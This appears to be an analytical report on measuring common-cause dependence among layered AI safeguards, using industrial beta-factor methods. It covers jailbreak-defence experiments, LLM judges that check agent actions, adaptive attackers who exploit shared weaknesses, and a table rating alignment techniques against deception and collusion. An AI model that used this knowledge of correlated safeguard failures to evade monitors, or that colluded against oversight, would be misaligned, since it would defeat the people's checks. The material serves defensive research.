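The failure records support the weights better than they support the grades. They show how often corrosion or incorrect calibration disabled several units, but SINTEF did not compare plants with and without a particular defence. It therefore had no direct evidence that a missing measure triples a cause's contribution, or that a well-documented one cuts it by 90%. It adapted the grades from a scale that the US nuclear regulator uses to classify potential common-cause failures. Expert judgment also helped set the weights of individual questions.

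One test of the checklist would be to score each of the six installations and see whether the scores explain why β was 5% at one and 40% at another. SINTEF reports no such comparison. A fair test would also need other installations, because the failures at these six helped set the weights.

Lundteigen notes that field data often reveal causes that existing checklists omit, but cover only the types of common-cause failure that have already happened.

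### Checking β at a single plant

SINTEF considers it impractical to replace the checklist value with a running plant's own record, because a single plant has too few common-cause failures. Gas detectors had only five common-cause events across all six installations. Even if every installation had the same underlying rate, each would have had about a 43% chance of recording no event during the review period. An owner who saw none therefore could not conclude that the plant's β was zero, or even below average.

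SINTEF proposes a Bayesian approach to combine the β assumed during design with later experience. If engineers assumed a β of 10% for shutdown valves and the plant then had no common-cause failures in ten years, they could lower the value somewhat, but not to zero. Operators were not making such updates when the study appeared.

The study gives no formula for this. One simple method is to treat the design value as if it came from some number of earlier failures. Suppose engineers give the 10% design value the weight of 50 failures, five of them common-cause, and the plant then has 20 failures, none common-cause. The combined estimate is 5/70, or 7.1%. With a weight of only ten failures, it would be 1/30, or 3.3%. The engineers have to decide how much to trust the design value, and with so few failures at the plant, that decision has a large effect on the estimate.

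Collecting records from more plants reduces this problem. The 2021 edition of the PDS data handbook draws on about thirty thousand maintenance notifications and work orders, which equipment experts and operating staff classified by hand (Hauge 2021, *New handbook*). SINTEF lists updated β values among the main changes since the 2013 edition, so an engineer working on a new plant should use those instead of the 2015 figures.

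## Two attempts to rate dependence among AI safeguards without measuring it

SINTEF could base its weights on recorded failures. Developers of AI safeguards have few such records, so some researchers have tried to predict joint failures from how the safeguards work. Dung and Mai judge which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) calculates a joint failure rate for the layers that protect a government chatbot and takes β from IEC 61508.

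### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai consider techniques that aim to make a model safe through its training or design. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The other six are:

- RLAIF, in which an AI evaluator guided by written principles gives the feedback
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
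- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems and uses the results to train a stronger one

A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. The seven are:

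- safety tax: developers cannot or will not bear the technique's cost
- capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps
- deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in their development
- collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine oversight
- emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas
- evaluation: judging a task is not much easier than doing it
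- generalization: good behaviour in training does not carry over safely to new situations

For each technique and condition, Dung and Mai ask whether the condition would undermine the technique, given how the technique works. Collusion does not threaten RLHF, for instance, because people provide the feedback and no small group of them has much influence. RLAIF is vulnerable because the evaluator could collude with the model in training. Some judgments have experimental support, since researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models trained with RLHF. Others rest on analogy, such as the judgment that RLAIF probably has the same weakness because it changes a model in much the same way as RLHF.

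In this table, "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
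| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization overlap most. They have the same six failure modes, and RLHF has five of them. All three fit the usual way of building language models and are easy to adopt. Representation engineering and Scientist AI overlap least, sharing no failure modes even if every unclear cell counts as a yes. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure mode, generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

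Dung and Mai give an example of ten techniques that would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were fully correlated. They note that a single technique that fails once in a hundred cases would be ten times safer than the ten fully correlated ones.

The table cannot show where between these extremes a real combination lies. It gives every failure mode the same weight, whether the result would be a minor lapse or a catastrophe, and it does not estimate how likely each condition is or how often a technique fails when the condition occurs. Two shared conditions can therefore receive the same pair of yeses even if one adds much more to the probability of joint failure. For example, a condition that has a 1% probability and always defeats both techniques adds 1 percentage point, while one that has a 10% probability and gives each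 technique an independent 10% chance of failing adds 0.1 percentage points.

Two techniques can also both get a yes for the same failure mode but be vulnerable under different conditions. RLHF struggles when a model becomes too advanced for people to judge, however gradually that happens. RLAIF struggles when a new model is so far ahead of the last one that the older model can't evaluate it. Slow progress to superhuman ability might therefore defeat RLHF but not RLAIF. The safety tax is a different kind of problem because it explains why nobody adopts a technique, not why the technique fails when it is needed.

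Some cells in Dung and Mai's table are debatable even by their own account. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. They call the analysis exploratory, and they left out monitoring and other controls that limit the harm from an imperfectly aligned model, so the table doesn't cover whether a classifier and a human reviewer would fail together.

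### CivicShield's calculation

Patil proposes seven layers for a chatbot, from access controls to human review, and estimates how often a "crescendo" attack would get past them. In such an attack, the user starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Four layers are relevant, with bypass probabilities that Patil estimated from the literature:

| Layer | Bypass probability |
|---|---|
| Semantic firewall, which checks the meaning of messages | 30% |
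| State machine, which tracks risk across the conversation | 15% |
| Anomaly detector | 20% |
| Human review | 5% |

If the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.045%. Patil accepts that this is too optimistic, because the first three layers all depend on understanding language. The adjusted formula is

P = P_ind^(1−ρ) × P_worst^ρ,

where P_ind is the independent result, P_worst is the bypass probability of the worst layer, and ρ runs from 0 for independence to 1 for complete correlation. With ρ = 0.3, the result is 0.00045^0.7 × 0.30^0.3, or about 0.32%. With ρ = 0.7, it is 0.00045^0.3 × 0.30^0.7, or about 4.3%. Patil describes the first value as optimistic and the second as pessimistic, but regards both as realistic. The choice between them changes the answer thirteenfold, and no data support either one.

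The published results do not follow from the formula:

| ρ | Result of the formula | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.045% | 0.045% |
| 0.3 | 0.32% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.3% | 8.2% |

The last published figure is impossible under the paper's own assumptions. If only 5% of attacks get past human review, no more than 5% can get past all four layers. The formula exceeds this limit when ρ is above about 0.72, because its result approaches the worst layer's 30% as ρ rises, when it should approach the best layer's 5%. Replacing 30% with 5% in the formula gives 0.18% for ρ = 0.3 and 1.2% for ρ = 0.7.

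The 5% is also doubtful, because Patil justifies it by noting that reviewers catch most *flagged* cases. The state machine and anomaly detector help decide which conversations reach a person. If all three automated layers miss an attack, a reviewer may never see it. Without the reviewer, the result assuming independence is 0.9%, twenty times the original figure.

A developer could not fix the formula by measuring a correlation and using it as ρ. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact joint miss rate as

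p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where φ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. With miss rates of 30% and 15%, φ cannot exceed about 0.64, because at that point the joint miss rate has reached 15%. The ρ in Patil's formula can go up to 1 for any set of layers, so it is a different quantity.

### Where CivicShield's β comes from

β has no role in those results. Patil uses it in a separate bound on the correlation between two layers' failures:

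correlation ≤ ω + β × (the smaller bypass probability).

Here ω measures how much information the two layers' inputs share, from 0 to 1. The second term covers attacks that work regardless of what a layer examines. Patil counts about one of the eight attack families as this type and sets β at no more than 0.15.

That is a count of categories, whereas β is a share of failures. If attackers favour the one family that works everywhere, that family could cause most of the joint failures. Patil also does not use the IEC checklist to reach 0.15, which is above the checklist's 10% maximum for sensors.

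The exact value of β hardly affects the bound. For the semantic firewall and the state machine, β adds only 0.15 × 0.15, or about 0.02. Most of the bound comes from ω, which Patil estimates at 0.05 to 0.15 for layers from different fields. The main text uses ω, but the proof in the appendix uses its square root, so an ω of 0.1 contributes either 0.10 or 0.32.

Patil's simulation gives some idea of the actual dependence. A four-layer prototype checked 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. The semantic firewall caught 70.9% of them and the anomaly detector caught 16.8%, but the layers together caught only 71.2%. The anomaly detector caught one of the 121 requests that the firewall missed. If their misses had been unrelated, it would have caught about 20.

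The likely reason is that the anomaly detector's inputs include the adversarial scores that the semantic firewall computes for messages. Patil expected low dependence because the layers draw on different fields, here network security and immunology. Checking whether one layer uses another's output would have revealed the connection without any theory of ω.

### Other models with a common-cause term

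Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, come closer to a scored checklist. They consider an AI auditor that looks for faults an AI agent has missed, and they grade the pair by the components it shares. Each grade has its own β:

| Grade | Shared components | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | 0.90 |
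| 1 | Different model version, but shared tools, guardrails or hosting | 0.70 |
| 2 | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | 0.46 |
| 3 | No shared learned component, and a separate route to the data | 0.05 |

If a developer does not disclose the components, the grade cannot exceed 1. If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, an independent auditor would catch 90% of the faults the agent missed. In the model, a grade 0 auditor catches 9.9% of those faults, a grade 2 auditor 50.9%, and a grade 3 auditor 85.9%.

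Only the 0.46 is based on a measurement of AI systems. It comes from a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families whose errors overlapped so much that they provided about two independent votes. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the judges rated generated text and did not audit agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values for grades 0 and 1, and took 0.05 from the top of an IEC range for programmable electronics.

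Even the 0.46 is only an upper limit, because two auditors with no common component can still miss the same faults when those faults are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare a model in which all the dependence comes from shared components with one in which it all comes from difficulty. Both models fit the panel's figures and predict the same rates at which one reviewer, or both of a pair, will miss a fault. For nine reviewers, the shared-component model predicts that all nine miss 4.64% of faults, while the difficulty model predicts 0.94%. Data on pairs of safeguards therefore cannot show whether replacing a shared component would help, and tests of at least three together are needed.

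*SAGE* (2026) leaves the common-cause term for the developer to measure. Suppose a shared problem that can disable every layer has a probability of at most γ, and the layers otherwise fail independently. The joint miss rate is then at most

γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the layers' miss rates).

As in the beta-factor model, the joint miss rate cannot fall below the common-cause term, γ. A developer who wants to guarantee a joint miss rate of 0.1% must therefore first get γ below 0.1%, for example by using safeguards from different vendors or trained on different data.

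Another option is to try every possible value of the common-cause share. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied three models that read a chemical's official safety page and vote on which hazard statements it lists. They varied the common-cause share of the strongest model's failures from 0 to 1. The upper estimate of the system's failure probability rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because the strongest model rarely fails. By comparison, raising the failure probability of the voting step from 0 to 10% increased the upper estimate from 6.1% to 15.5%. Assuming a common-cause share does little harm here because the conclusion barely depends on it, whereas CivicShield's conclusion does depend on ρ.

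Two other papers describe dependence between a system and its checker. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a verifier that would catch 90% of errors catches only 45% if it has a 50% chance of sharing the error's cause. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses a ratio that a developer could measure: the verifier's miss rate on flaws made by the system it checks, divided by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. If the verifier misses 30% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the ratio is 3.

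### Safeguards against an intelligent adversary

Attackers can adapt to a system's defences, unlike physical hazards to a plant such as snow and sea spray. They can make safeguards fail together when they otherwise would not, so a low correlation between failures in ordinary use may be falsely reassuring.

Suppose a filter misses the 10% of harmful requests that arrive in an unusual encoding, and refusal training fails on the 10% that are framed as fiction. If the two features are unrelated, 1% of requests have both and get through. An attacker who discovers both weaknesses can frame every request as fiction, encode it, and succeed almost every time, even though the safeguards have not changed and still share no components. Patil cites a study of twelve defences in which adaptive attackers got through more than 90% of the time, although earlier reports had put attack success near zero for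 most of those defences.

The objection is weaker against Dung and Mai's table, because deception and collusion already describe AI systems that work against their safeguards. It is more serious for any method that produces a single number.

The best reply is to state the dependence for a specific adversary, including what the attacker knows and how many attempts they can make. In the example, the joint miss rate is 1% for ordinary harmful requests and nearly 100% for an attacker who knows both weaknesses, so an average would describe neither group. If 5% of requests came from such attackers, each safeguard would miss about 14.5% overall and both would miss about 6%, almost three times the rate expected if their misses were independent. The safeguards would look strongly dependent even though their misses are unrelated within each group.

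Researchers can measure joint failure in this way. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes a study of seven jailbreak defences against one adaptive adversary. Ghanem and Al-Bander also report a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the type of fault. In their model, an internal audit that uses the agent's own model family and the provider's logs finds 3% of faults on average, but none if the adversary picks a type that the logs cannot reveal.

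Dependence also matters more when attackers are persistent. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the probability of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N, assuming n independent defences that each fail with probability p. With four defences and p = 0.1, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of success. If a common cause raises the chance that all four fail on a given attempt from 0.01% to 1%, the attacker's chance of success rises to about 63%.

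The reply implies, however, that an AI stack would need a separate β for each kind of attacker. Each value could become obsolete when attackers learn a new technique, even if the developer changed nothing, whereas a plant's β can stay the same for as long as its equipment and procedures do. Against the attacker who knows both weaknesses, a bigger problem than β is that each safeguard misses nearly everything on its own. A dependence checklist would not reveal that, so the developer would have to test each safeguard against that attacker. Patil describes a similar attacker, who maps CivicShield's defences over several sessions and then starts a new conversation that stays below every threshold. Patil calls this the framework's most challenging threat.

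## Seven jailbreak safeguards around one model

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer out of a model despite its safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, in pairs and all together, and recorded which attacks got through.

Most of the work used Vicuna-7B, an older, freely downloadable model. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose it for its weak safety training, because safeguards that rarely fail leave almost no joint failures to count. They then repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, a model of the same size that refuses much more readily. Both models are far less capable than current ones.

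The test set contained 100 kinds of harmful request, or behaviours. For each one, an automated search looked for a prompt that would get a harmful answer past a particular safeguard, using full knowledge of how that safeguard worked. A separate language model graded the answers. Every attack ran three times with different random choices. Another type of attack used a language model to rewrite the request based on the target's replies. It tried about 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with about 720 for the search.

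The table gives the share of attacks on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer.

| Safeguard | How it works | Search | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds an instruction that encourages refusal | 75% | 7% |
| Early-layer probe | Classifies requests from the model's internal activity at an early stage of processing | 75% | 21% |
| Anomaly statistic | Scores how unusual the text looks, without using a model | 74% | 24% |
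| Middle-layer probe | Like the early-layer probe, but at a middle stage | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs the model on four slightly altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers with a separate trained model | 3% | 19% |

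Five of the safeguards made no detectable difference against the search, and the aggregator made a small one. Only the guard model stopped most attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probes and the text filters to block just 1% of ordinary instructions, so stricter settings might have stopped more attacks.

The rewriting attack had a much smaller budget than the search and did worse against every safeguard except the guard model, where it succeeded six times as often. It changed the request itself into something the guard model classified as harmless, whereas the search changed only the surrounding text. An estimate of joint failure based on the search alone would therefore use a miss rate for the guard model that is far too low for an attacker who rewrites requests.

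### Three ways to count joint failures

An attacker who works on one safeguard at a time ends up with a different prompt for each. This makes it easy to confuse three quantities, which Alotaibi and Ahmed measured separately:

- Behaviour overlap: whether the same harmful behaviours are reachable past each safeguard when the attacker can use a different prompt for each.
- Same-prompt failure: whether two safeguards both miss one identical prompt.
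- Whole-stack success: how often an attacker who works against the complete stack gets a harmful answer.

Suppose one filter screens for strange wording and another for harmful meaning, and an attacker can get the same 70 behaviours past each. The behaviour overlap is then complete. But if only fluent prompts get past the wording filter and only garbled ones get past the meaning filter, no prompt gets past both, so the same-prompt failure rate is zero.

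How often safeguards fail on the same prompts does not determine how often attacks get past the full stack. An attacker facing two filters would look for new prompts that get past both. Some safeguards also change the prompt or the model's answer, so the next safeguard checks different text than it would alone.

Engineers seldom need these distinctions. Two pressure sensors on one vessel, for example, face the same rise in pressure, and neither changes what the other measures. For AI safeguards, same-prompt failure is closest to what β describes. A β cannot be calculated from behaviour overlap, because the safeguards never faced the same demand. A safety claim, however, depends on whole-stack success. A developer could use a β for same-prompt failure to predict whole-stack success, but would still have to attack the assembled stack to test the prediction.

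### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

The exact formula for two layers' joint miss rate, p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)), applies when both safeguards check the same prompt. If each misses 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a φ of 0.1 gives 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.019, or 1.9%. The beta-factor formula gives 1.8% for a β of 0.1. In general, φ and β are similar when two safeguards have the same low miss rate.

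The beta-factor formula gives wrong results at the high miss rates in this experiment. Two safeguards that each miss 70% would jointly miss 49% if their misses were independent. With β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.7 + (0.9 × 0.7)² = 0.467, so a common cause appears to make the pair safer. The formula ignores the overlap between common-cause and separate failures, an approximation that is reasonable only when both are rare.

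The correlation formula doesn't have this problem. It also works for behaviour overlap, with behaviours in place of prompts. Attacks on the anomaly statistic succeeded for 74% of behaviours and attacks on the aggregator for 65%, with a φ of 0.525. The formula adds the product of the two rates, 0.481, to a second term, 0.525 × 0.209 = 0.110. Both safeguards failed on about 59% of behaviours, compared with 48% if their failures had been unrelated.

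### As much correlation with no safeguards at all

The six safeguards other than the guard model form fifteen pairs. Their φ for behaviour overlap ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, which looks like strong dependence.

The search depends partly on chance, however, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also checked how closely repeated runs agreed. They attacked the bare model three times and correlated the results. The three φ values ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, with an average of 0.620. Only five of the fifteen pairs exceeded this baseline average, by at most 0.026. Using a human annotator's labels where they were available lowered the baseline to 0.594 and left none of the fifteen pairs above it.

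These safeguards do not fail independently, since a φ of 0.6 is far from zero. But the experiment gives no reason to attribute the dependence to any particular combination of safeguards.

Another part of the experiment, in which Alotaibi and Ahmed ran every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts, suggests why. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the anomaly statistic blocked 7 and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. A safeguard that blocks nothing fails whenever the bare model gives a harmful answer. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe therefore had a same-prompt φ of exactly 1, although one checks the probability of the text and the other checks the model's internal activity. Comparing separate attacks on two such safeguards is almost the same as comparing two attacks on the bare model, so one would expect a φ near the baseline. The result is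 weak evidence about whether two *effective* safeguards with different mechanisms would fail together.

Some behaviours were also harder than others to get from the model, whatever the safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this difficulty by the attack's success rate against the bare model. Once they controlled for it, the average φ of the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. In a statistical model that estimated each behaviour's difficulty from all the attacks, difficulty accounted for 83% of the correlation. For Llama-2, where the search succeeded against the bare model on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, controlling for difficulty removed just 34% of the correlation.

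"Difficulty" here depends on the model that all seven safeguards surround. An engineer might reasonably call that model a shared component and its weak refusals a common cause. Better refusal training could reduce the joint failures of every pair of safeguards at once. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, testing the effect of the shared model would require changing it while keeping the safeguards the same.

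### Why difficulty makes independent safeguards fail together

Software engineers studied this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. The system would run all the versions at once and use the majority's answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that independently developed versions fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

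The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose half of all demands are difficult, with a 0.2 chance of getting past any given safeguard, and the other half are easy, with no chance. Each safeguard then misses 10% of demands overall. Two safeguards with nothing in common both miss a difficult demand with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and neither misses an easy one. The joint miss rate is therefore half of 0.04, or 2%, rather than the 1% obtained by multiplying the overall rates.

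If one safeguard misses a demand, that demand must belong to the difficult half, so the chance that the other safeguard also misses it rises from 10% to 20%. The two safeguards therefore have a φ of 0.11 even though they share no model, data or staff.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the general result. Let θ be the difficulty of a demand, meaning the probability that a safeguard chosen at random will miss it. Then

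joint miss rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

In the example, the mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.01, so the squared mean plus the variance is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, or 2%. The dependence comes from the variation in difficulty, not its level. If every demand had a difficulty of 0.2, each safeguard would miss more, but their misses would be independent.

As in Ghanem and Al-Bander's comparison, difficulty affects larger stacks differently from a common cause. Adding a third safeguard to the example would lower the joint miss rate to half of 0.2³, or 0.4%. An engineer who knew only the pair's joint miss rate of 2% could fit it with a β of about 0.12, but the beta-factor model would then predict 1.3% for three safeguards. Treating difficulty as a common cause in a checklist would therefore underestimate the benefit of the third safeguard.

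Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the classic experiment on separately written software. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random test cases.

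The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds the numbers. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a line.

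Knight and Leveson suggest difficulty as one explanation for these shared mistakes. Another is that compilers and tests catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. AI developers could produce a similar effect if they all tested their safeguards on the same public sets of harmful requests and fixed the failures they found.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

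Redundancy still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. For the 1986 programs, Littlewood and colleagues likewise report that groups of three were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were less reliable than some single programs.

With AI, it is harder to separate difficulty from shared origins. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as a possible reason for the joint failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly argues that when some AI systems write software and others check it, what they have in common also affects which cases are difficult for both. If so, different training data might reduce a dependence that looks like a fixed property of the demands.

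The most promising response is to choose safeguards that tend to miss different demands. Littlewood and colleagues call this forced diversity, in which managers require the teams to use different methods instead of hoping that they will make different mistakes. Suppose one safeguard misses 20% of the demands in one half of the demand set and none in the other half, while a second safeguard does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall, but they never miss the same demand. Different mechanisms do not guarantee this, and *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (1999) concludes that even systems with different functions are likely to have positively correlated failures.

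### Attacks on the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search against the full stack on Vicuna, the six safeguards other than the guard model, and four pairs. They compared the results with predictions from the separate attacks, counting a behaviour only if the attacker had got it past every safeguard in the combination.

| Safeguards | Predicted success | Measured success | Success against the best single safeguard |
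|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Anomaly statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards together improved on the best one by only about 7 percentage points. If their failures were independent, multiplying their miss rates would give an attack success rate of 14%, but the actual rate was 57%.

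In all five combinations without the guard model, measured success was also higher than the prediction from behaviour overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to interactions between the safeguards, but chance in the search could account for much of it. Two attacks on the bare model each succeed on 74% of behaviours and have a φ of 0.62, so by the correlation formula both succeed on only about 67%. A prediction based on that overlap would therefore be about 7 points too low even with no safeguards in place. The predictions for the four pairs were too low by a similar amount, 7 to 9 points.

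The evidence of interaction is stronger for harmless requests, where no search was involved. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. With one safeguard added, it refused between 8 and 39, depending on the safeguard. Sixty requests were refused in at least one of these separate tests, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. The refusal prompt changes the instructions the model receives, and the aggregator replaces the original prompt with altered copies, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

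The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a separate test. Five of its seven safeguards had made no detectable difference to the search's success rate, so users would face most of these refusals for little protection. A β for missed attacks would not account for refusals of harmless requests.

### Awarding points for diversity

The stack would score well on the IEC's diversity questions because its safeguards use text statistics, internal activity, a separately trained model and majority voting. But these differences did not produce measurable diversity in their failures.

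The ranking of the pairs slightly supports such questions. The two probes, which are the most alike, had the highest φ, and the five pairs of the aggregator with another of the weaker safeguards had the lowest. But the uncertainty range for a typical pair was about 0.34 wide, more than twice the gap between the highest and lowest values. The aggregator's results also varied most from one attack to the next, which by itself would lower its correlations.

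Awarding points for a difference between two safeguards makes little sense when one of them stops nothing. Before awarding any points for diversity, an assessor could require evidence that each safeguard prevents some harmful answers under the attack in question. The number of prompts a safeguard blocks is not sufficient evidence. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those would not have produced a harmful answer anyway, and the probe's failures had a φ of 0.965 with those of the bare model.

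Very strong safeguards cause a different problem by keeping φ low even when failures overlap. The search got 3% of behaviours past the guard model and 72% past the likelihood filter. With rates this far apart, φ cannot exceed about 0.11, even if every behaviour that gets past the guard model also gets past the filter. The measured φ was 0.110, so the filter failed on every behaviour on which the guard model failed, even though a φ this low looks like near-independence.

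The value of β for this pair depends on which safeguard's failures are the baseline. The filter failed every time the guard model did, which suggests a β of 100%, but the guard model shared only about 4% of the filter's failures. For a developer deciding whether to add the filter to the guard model, the relevant figure is 100%, because the filter would add no protection against the search.

φ is undefined when either member of a pair never fails. Of the 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested, 27 never failed, which left φ undefined for 615 of the 761 pairs in different languages. Llama-2 came close to the same problem. Repeated attacks on the bare model gave φ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which were too unstable to serve as a baseline, and none of 300 attacks got past the full stack.

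## Rule filters and model judges checking an agent's actions

The seven jailbreak safeguards all surrounded one model, and several worked by reading or rerunning it. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang of the University of Lancashire studied five layers with less in common. Four are language-model judges, and the fifth is a filter of hand-written rules that uses no model.

These safeguards check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as running a command that deletes a database, before the agent carries them out. The filter has 174 rules, each a text pattern to look for in the proposed action. The judges are GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. Every layer returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block, or review, which passes the decision to a person.

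The test set has 1,119 actions, of which 560 should be blocked. They come from three collections:

- 300 actions on which the developers tuned the rules
- 630 actions written later by the same project, whose members added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap
- 189 actions involving cloud services, databases and software supply chains, which the rules were not written for

The filter's results on the first two collections therefore overstate its performance. *AgentTrust* (2026), an earlier paper on the same software, reports 96.7% accuracy on the 630 actions but notes that this was measured after the patches. All the actions were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the safeguards.

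### Two judges, or one judge and the rules

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions (10.5%). If their misses were independent, both would have missed about six actions (1.1%), but they both missed 29 (5.2%). The rules missed 75 actions (13.4%), but the rules and Opus both missed only seven (1.3%), close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. These counts treat a review verdict as a catch.

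Yang does not calculate a beta factor, but the formula for misses per demand gives one. For the two judges, the equation is

β × 0.105 + ((1 − β) × 0.105)² = 0.052,

and the solution is a β of about 0.46. For the rules and Opus, separate misses alone would produce a joint miss rate of 1.4%, slightly more than the measured rate, so β is about zero. The counts are small. Their 95% intervals allow a β between roughly 0.28 and 0.69 for the two judges, and up to about 0.12 for the rules and Opus.

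A β of 0.46 is far above the IEC checklist's maximum of 10%, and above Humphreys' maximum of 30%. A developer who scored two judges on either scale would underestimate their dependence even with the worst possible answers.

Dividing the joint misses by one safeguard's misses would overstate β, because some joint misses are coincidences. The rules missed seven of the 59 dangerous actions that Opus missed, or 12%, but they missed 13.4% of all the dangerous actions, so chance alone would produce about as many joint misses.

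The error grows with the miss rate. Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky scripts from RedCode-Exec, another team's test set, and the rules failed to stop 431 of them (77%). Even if a judge's misses were independent of the rules' misses, the rules would also miss about 77% of the scripts the judge missed. An assessor who used that share as β would rate an independent pair as more dependent than Haiku and Opus.

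### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang measures dependence by asking how many independent layers would give the same joint miss rate. If g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, n independent layers with that miss rate would all miss a fraction gⁿ of the demands. Solving for n gives

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For Haiku and Opus, n is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054), or 1.32, so the pair counts as about one and a third layers. For the rules and Opus, n is 2.06, slightly more than two because they shared fewer misses than expected by chance.

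The value of n can exceed 1 even when one layer adds nothing. Suppose one safeguard misses 1% of demands, and a second misses 50%, including every demand the first misses. The joint miss rate is 1% and g is about 7.1%, so n is 1.74. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible n beside each result.

In the next table, a review verdict counts as a miss. The last column applies the beta-factor formula to the counts, using the geometric mean of the two miss rates, and is not one of Yang's results.

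| Pair | Misses alone | Missed by both | Expected if unrelated | Equivalent layers | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 61, 107 | 53 | 12 | 1.22 | 0.64 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 76, 107 | 52 | 15 | 1.30 | 0.54 |
| Haiku and Opus | 76, 61 | 35 | 8 | 1.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 55, 76 | 31 | 7 | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 55, 61 | 27 | 6 | 1.34 | 0.43 |
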